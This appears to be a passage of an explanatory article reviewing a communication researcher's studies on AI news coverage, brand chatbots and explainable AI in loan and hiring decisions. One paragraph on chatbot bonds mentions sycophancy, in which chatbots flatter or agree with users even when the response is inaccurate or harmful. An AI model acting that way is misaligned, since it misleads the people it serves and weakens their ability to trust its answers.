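Vicsek and colleagues found little extravagant praise of AI. Journalists wrote more often about how it had disappointed earlier expectations, and most articles did neither. The number of AI articles in the three newspapers, which the team tracked from 2010 to 2024, began to climb around 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT's release. The 2019 study covers the first climb but not the peak. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to analyze articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. They found that coverage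 became more critical over time, which is consistent with the increase in negative articles that the 2019 study found in 2018.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage of AI in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they too rejected the idea that journalists had simply hyped AI. They found that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but left its direction open, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for resistance.

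Magalhães and Smit looked for recurring ways of talking about AI instead of counting risks and benefits, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2019 percentages. But they suggest that an article can list risks and benefits in equal numbers and still present the technology as something nobody can stop or redirect, which the 2019 codes would miss. This is part of framing under Entman's definition, which includes the remedies that a text promotes.

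Essenfelder and Ranieri were more critical in *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*. They analyzed 104 articles from the Brazilian newspapers O Globo and Folha de S.Paulo and judged the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion. Magalhães and Smit had found struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens in Folha's coverage. The two teams asked different questions, and an article can report a power struggle superficially.

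Findings about American newspapers may not apply elsewhere. Bárbara Mota used software to analyze 6,829 articles from 2010 to 2024 in twelve newspapers, half from the Global North and half from the Global South. According to Freie Universität Berlin (2026), she found fundamentally different narratives about AI in the two regions.

These studies are hard to compare because nearly every team uses its own list of frames. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, proposes shared categories for news about new technologies, with additional ones for each technology. For example, "revolutionary" applies to both big data and generative AI, while "human-like" applies only to generative AI. With a common list, researchers could repeat the 2019 study on current newspapers and know that any change came from the coverage and not from the categories.

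## What has she argued and tested about how people should deal with AI?

Chuan's clearest public statement of opinion is a short essay she wrote with Michel Dupagne to close *Artificial Intelligence and Journalism* (Broussard, Diakopoulos and colleagues, 2019), a forum in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*. They argued that everyone should help decide what AI is for. Her later experiments deal with systems whose purpose somebody else has already decided, such as a company's chatbot or a lender's loan program.

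### The case against fear

Dupagne and Chuan expected AI to change the news business whatever journalists thought of it. Newsrooms already used it for searching, advertisers used it to write copy, and China's Xinhua News Agency had tested artificial news anchors. They worried that journalists would give up real benefits "out of fear of the unknown". They thought journalists could still decide how much AI would affect their daily work if they understood what it could do.

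The essay rejects the label "naive technological determinists", people who think technology shapes society by itself. Yet it predicts that AI will "unavoidably alter" the news industry. These positions are consistent only if journalists can choose how AI enters the industry but not whether it does. Magalhães's objection to presenting AI as inevitable applies here, because people who believe a change is unavoidable have little reason to consider refusing it.

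The essay then describes four aims that textbooks distinguish for AI: machines that think like humans, think rationally, act like humans or act rationally. Dupagne and Chuan favored the last, the prevailing view in computer science. On this view, researchers set a precise goal and an objective measure of how well the program meets it. For example, a driverless car should stop at a red light, as a sensible driver would, and anyone can check whether it did.

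Dupagne and Chuan saw two difficulties. People may disagree about the right action, for example when every available maneuver would injure someone. The goal can also be harmful, as when a bot efficiently spreads fake news as its makers intended. They concluded that computer scientists and engineers should develop the algorithms, but that "it is everyone's responsibility to define the goal for AI applications".

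That principle is attractive, but the essay does not explain how everyone would take part. A bank's customers, for example, do not set the goal of its loan program. In the same forum, Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, asked which humans "human-centered" AI puts at the center, and pointed out that its failures do the most harm to communities that have already suffered discrimination.

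In their essay, Dupagne and Chuan proposed a conceptual course for journalism students on AI's strengths, weaknesses, ethical problems and uses in the media, without compulsory coding. They doubted that students with no background in programming or statistics would gain much from building AI applications in Python. Chuan already taught a conceptual course called "Design with AI". Such courses could help future reporters write the more specific coverage recommended in the newspaper study, though the essay includes no evidence that they do.

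Meredith Broussard of New York University had opened the forum with a different warning, against "technochauvinism", the assumption that technical solutions are always better than others. She had heard the same promises about technology for three decades, and she compared an enthusiastic 1988 article about desktop publishing with a 2016 memo about automated journalism. She added that AI specialists are expensive and that not every newsroom needs them.

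Broussard, like Dupagne and Chuan, wanted journalism to remain human storytelling and journalists to learn what AI can and can't do. Dupagne and Chuan also conceded that media researchers had favored innovation and paid too little attention to why people resist or abandon new technology. The essays differ mostly on which mistake newsrooms are more likely to make. Broussard feared that they would adopt tools they didn't need, while Dupagne and Chuan feared that they would ignore tools they did need. The more relevant concern could be different for a small local paper than for a national one.

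### Experiments with friendly chatbots

With Tsai, Chuan studied chatbots that represent brands, guided by two ideas from communication research. Social presence is the feeling of being with a real person while communicating through a medium. Parasocial interaction is a one-sided interaction that resembles a relationship, such as a viewer's sense of knowing a television host. *Loneliness to consumption intention* explains that Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term and that researchers have since extended it to brands and chatbots.

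Tsai, Liu and Chuan (2021), in *How chatbots' social presence communication enhances consumer engagement*, compared four versions of a brand chatbot, varying whether its messages conveyed high or low social presence and whether its profile looked human. The more sociable messages strengthened parasocial interaction and the sense of a dialogue. These perceptions increased engagement, satisfaction with the conversation and liking for the brand. A human-like profile made the sociable messages more effective.

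In *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* (2024), Tsai and Chuan used a similar design in Taiwan. They ran the experiment in late 2019, well before ChatGPT, with 168 people and four scripted Red Bull chatbots. Each participant talked to one bot for at least three minutes. All four bots offered the same short videos, such as clips of Red Bull's soapbox races. Two had a human name, Xiao-Luo, and a cartoon face, while the other two had the name "Red Bull bot" and a picture of the product.

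Each pair had a sociable bot and a plain one. The sociable bots asked about the participant's day and used emojis, jokes and the participant's name. If someone enjoyed a video, the sociable bot's reply included "You're making me blush", while the plain bot replied "great". The plain bots also asked for the participant's name but never used it in a greeting, which may have made them seem a little rude rather than neutral.

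Sociable messages raised the average rating for warmth from 4.30 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale, and the rating for fun, or hedonic value, from 4.07 to 4.47. Both ratings were much lower with the human name and face, which Tsai and Chuan had expected to help as well. In the table, exact figures come from the paper and approximate ones are calculated from its averages.

| Chatbot | Warmth | Fun |
|---|---|---|
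| Human name and face, sociable | 4.46 | about 3.0 |
| Human name and face, plain | 3.09 | about 3.0 |
| Product picture, sociable | about 5.3 | 5.97 |
| Product picture, plain | about 5.5 | 5.13 |

Sociable messages made Xiao-Luo seem warmer, but still not as warm as the bot with a product picture, with or without such messages. They increased fun only for the product-picture bot. The results support the 2021 finding that a human-like profile makes sociable messages more effective, but only for warmth, and mainly because Xiao-Luo scored so low on warmth without them.

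Tsai and Chuan suggest that a human face led people to expect a better conversation than a scripted bot could provide. People may also have enjoyed the contrast between an obvious machine and its chatty messages. Or the product picture may have tied the bot more closely to Red Bull. If so, the experiment partly compared a familiar brand with an unfamiliar cartoon, and a picture of a robot would have made a cleaner comparison.

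The name and picture had a surprisingly large effect. A common measure of effect size, partial eta squared, can be calculated here from the published F statistic and the 162 degrees of freedom for error:

179.19 / (179.19 + 162) ≈ 0.53

The name and picture account for about 53% of the variation in fun that the other factors in the analysis leave unexplained. The same calculation gives about 4% for sociable messages. It would be odd if a name and a picture usually mattered so much more than several minutes of conversation, so this result needs repeating.

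Tsai and Chuan treated warmth and fun as mediators, the steps through which a bot's design affects engagement, liking for the brand and willingness to recommend the website. Sociable messages affected these outcomes through warmth only for Xiao-Luo and through fun only for the bot with the product picture. However, participants rated everything in the same survey, and the correlation between fun and willingness to recommend the site was 0.90, so they may have been expressing one general opinion of the experience several times. The survey also can't show that fun came before willingness to recommend.

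All three outcomes matter to Red Bull, but they provide little evidence of whether the chatbot was good for the person using it. One question about engagement was whether participants had been able to block out distractions, but the survey did not measure whether they had learned anything useful or could make a better decision about what to drink. The sociable bot advertised the product even when it couldn't interpret an answer, by joking in its apology that it needed some Red Bull for energy.

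A stronger bond can also have drawbacks. *Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples’ usage intention* cites research linking parasocial interaction with chatbots to greater dependence on them. Sycophancy is a further problem with newer chatbots. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes it as a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when the response may be inaccurate or harmful. Tsai and Chuan expect that chatbots with highly personalized responses may become important sources of persuasion. A friendly manner can make people less careful about bad advice just as easily as it can help them take in good advice.

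### Explanations for people who had no choice

Chuan's research uses the term "imposed users" for people who are affected by an AI system's decisions although they never chose to use it. Someone who needs a loan, for example, may have to accept the lender's software. The University of Miami's description of her project, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists health, finance and criminal justice as areas where such decisions matter.

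Explainable AI (XAI) gives people reasons for a system's output, and developers often hope it will increase trust. Chuan also wanted to know whether it could make people more alert to algorithmic bias, the systematic errors or disadvantages that an automated system produces for some groups.

Chuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *EXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for facilitating recognition of algorithmic bias*, tested explanation by example, in which a system shows users cases that resemble their own. For instance, if a program assesses a photograph of a mole on dark skin and displays its three closest matches, all on pale skin, the patient might reasonably suspect that the program's data include few people like her.

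The experiment supported this idea. When the examples did not match their circumstances, participants felt that the system was unfair and excluded them. This discouraged blind trust and made them more aware that incomplete data can cause bias. The effect also depended on whether they had experienced discrimination.

This method is best suited to finding people who are missing from the data. It may not help when they are present but the data record unfair treatment. If a bank has often refused qualified women, its program can show a woman several very similar applicants who were all refused. These examples match her case well, even though the earlier decisions were biased. Poor matches can also come from a bad method of choosing examples, so they are a reason to investigate a system, not proof that it is biased.

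Chuan, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, examined loan applications using a decision tree, the kind of model Chuan's accompaniment program used to sort melody notes. A lender's tree might first check whether an applicant earns more than $40,000 and then whether her debts are below a certain limit. A rejected applicant can follow these steps to the point where the system refused her.

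The team measured perceived procedural justice, which is how fair people find the process, and perceived informational justice, which is how well they think it was explained to them. The decision tree improved both, even among people whose applications the system denied. An opportunity to appeal also improved both. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

In *Illuminating the AI Black Box*, Chuan and Sun compared the effects of a decision tree, an explanation using examples, a counterfactual explanation (what would have led to a different decision), and no explanation. Explanations improved perceived justice and fairness, though by different amounts depending on the type. The experiment had 145 participants in four groups of about 36. With groups that small, it could easily miss a difference between two explanations smaller than about two-thirds of a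 standard deviation, the size it had an 80% chance of detecting.

### Can an explanation make a bad system look fair?

In the 2024 and 2025 experiments, explanations had nearly opposite effects. Examples made people more suspicious of a system, while a decision tree improved their opinion of a system that had refused them. Either reaction could be justified or mistaken, depending on how the system works.

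A lender's decision tree might refuse applicants from certain neighborhoods where most residents belong to one minority. A refused applicant can see exactly which rule applied to her, so she may feel well informed. But her path through the tree doesn't show refusal rates for different groups, which she would need to discover the bias. It also doesn't show how many refused applicants would have repaid their loans, which she would need to judge the system's accuracy.

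*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a process can be fair by an objective standard and still seem unfair to the people it affects. Perceived fairness is worth measuring, because people who are denied a loan deserve a reason they can understand. But a lender that used it as its only test could improve its score by rewriting its explanations without changing its decisions.

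Appeals raise the same concern. An appeal can correct a wrong refusal if someone reads it and has the power to change the decision. A lender that rejected every appeal might still get credit for allowing appeals, at least until customers found out. Counting how many wrong decisions were reversed would be a stronger test of a right to appeal.

More useful explanations are possible. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, a study of automated loan decisions, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) found that people wanted consistent explanations and recommendations they could act on. They also wanted to know whether a change such as a higher income always helped. An applicant could use that information to improve her next application or to challenge a refusal that didn't follow the stated rule.

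How likely are people to notice bias without such help? In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had participants play hiring managers choosing between pairs of candidates. They made 20 choices alone, 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant and 20 more alone. In the middle round, 14 pairs contained a man and a woman. For these pairs, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others.

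When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the assistant's recommendation about 70% of the time. Only eight of the 294 participants in the final sample reported any systematic bias. More may have noticed it, because the question about what they had noticed was optional and did not mention bias. Still, about 65% of participants made a substantive comment on the assistant, and many of them tried to work out its rules. Some guessed that it valued education or preferred the candidate on the left.

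About half of the participants also saw counterfactual explanations, such as that the assistant would have recommended the other candidate if that person's education score had been higher. In the mixed pairs, this explanation was clear and plausible but false, because gender alone decided the recommendation. The explanations did not significantly change how much participants trusted the assistant or how often they agreed with it.

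The explanations did seem to affect the final round. Participants who had seen none shifted toward the gender the assistant had favored, while those who had seen explanations shifted toward the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people resist the assistant without fully recognizing its bias. The reversal was unexpected and the analysis included only 130 participants, so the finding needs confirmation. Even if it is confirmed, replacing a preference for men with a preference for women would not make hiring fair.

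These participants made the decisions, so they were not imposed users, as the candidates would be in a real company. The experiment is therefore most relevant to the common proposal that a human should check an AI system's recommendations. A checker who sees one plausible case at a time may miss a pattern that a count by gender would reveal. Candidates have more at stake and might be more suspicious, but they usually see only their own result.

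### Knowing how well you judge AI

*The Illusion of Knowing* (Liao, Chuan and colleagues, 2026) studied how well 506 people judged the accuracy of AI-generated health information about cancer, and how well they thought they had done. People who performed poorly overestimated their ability and people who performed well underestimated it, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The strength of the effect depended on how much participants knew about cancer.

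Part of such a pattern can arise even if poor performers are no worse than others at judging their own skill. Suppose everyone who takes a ten-question test guesses that they got six right. Those who got three right overestimate their score by three, and those who got nine right underestimate it by three. Whether or not poor performers are worse at judging themselves, confidence is a poor guide to skill, so the instructor of a course such as "Design with AI" would learn more by giving students AI-generated claims to check than by asking whether they now feel able to check them.
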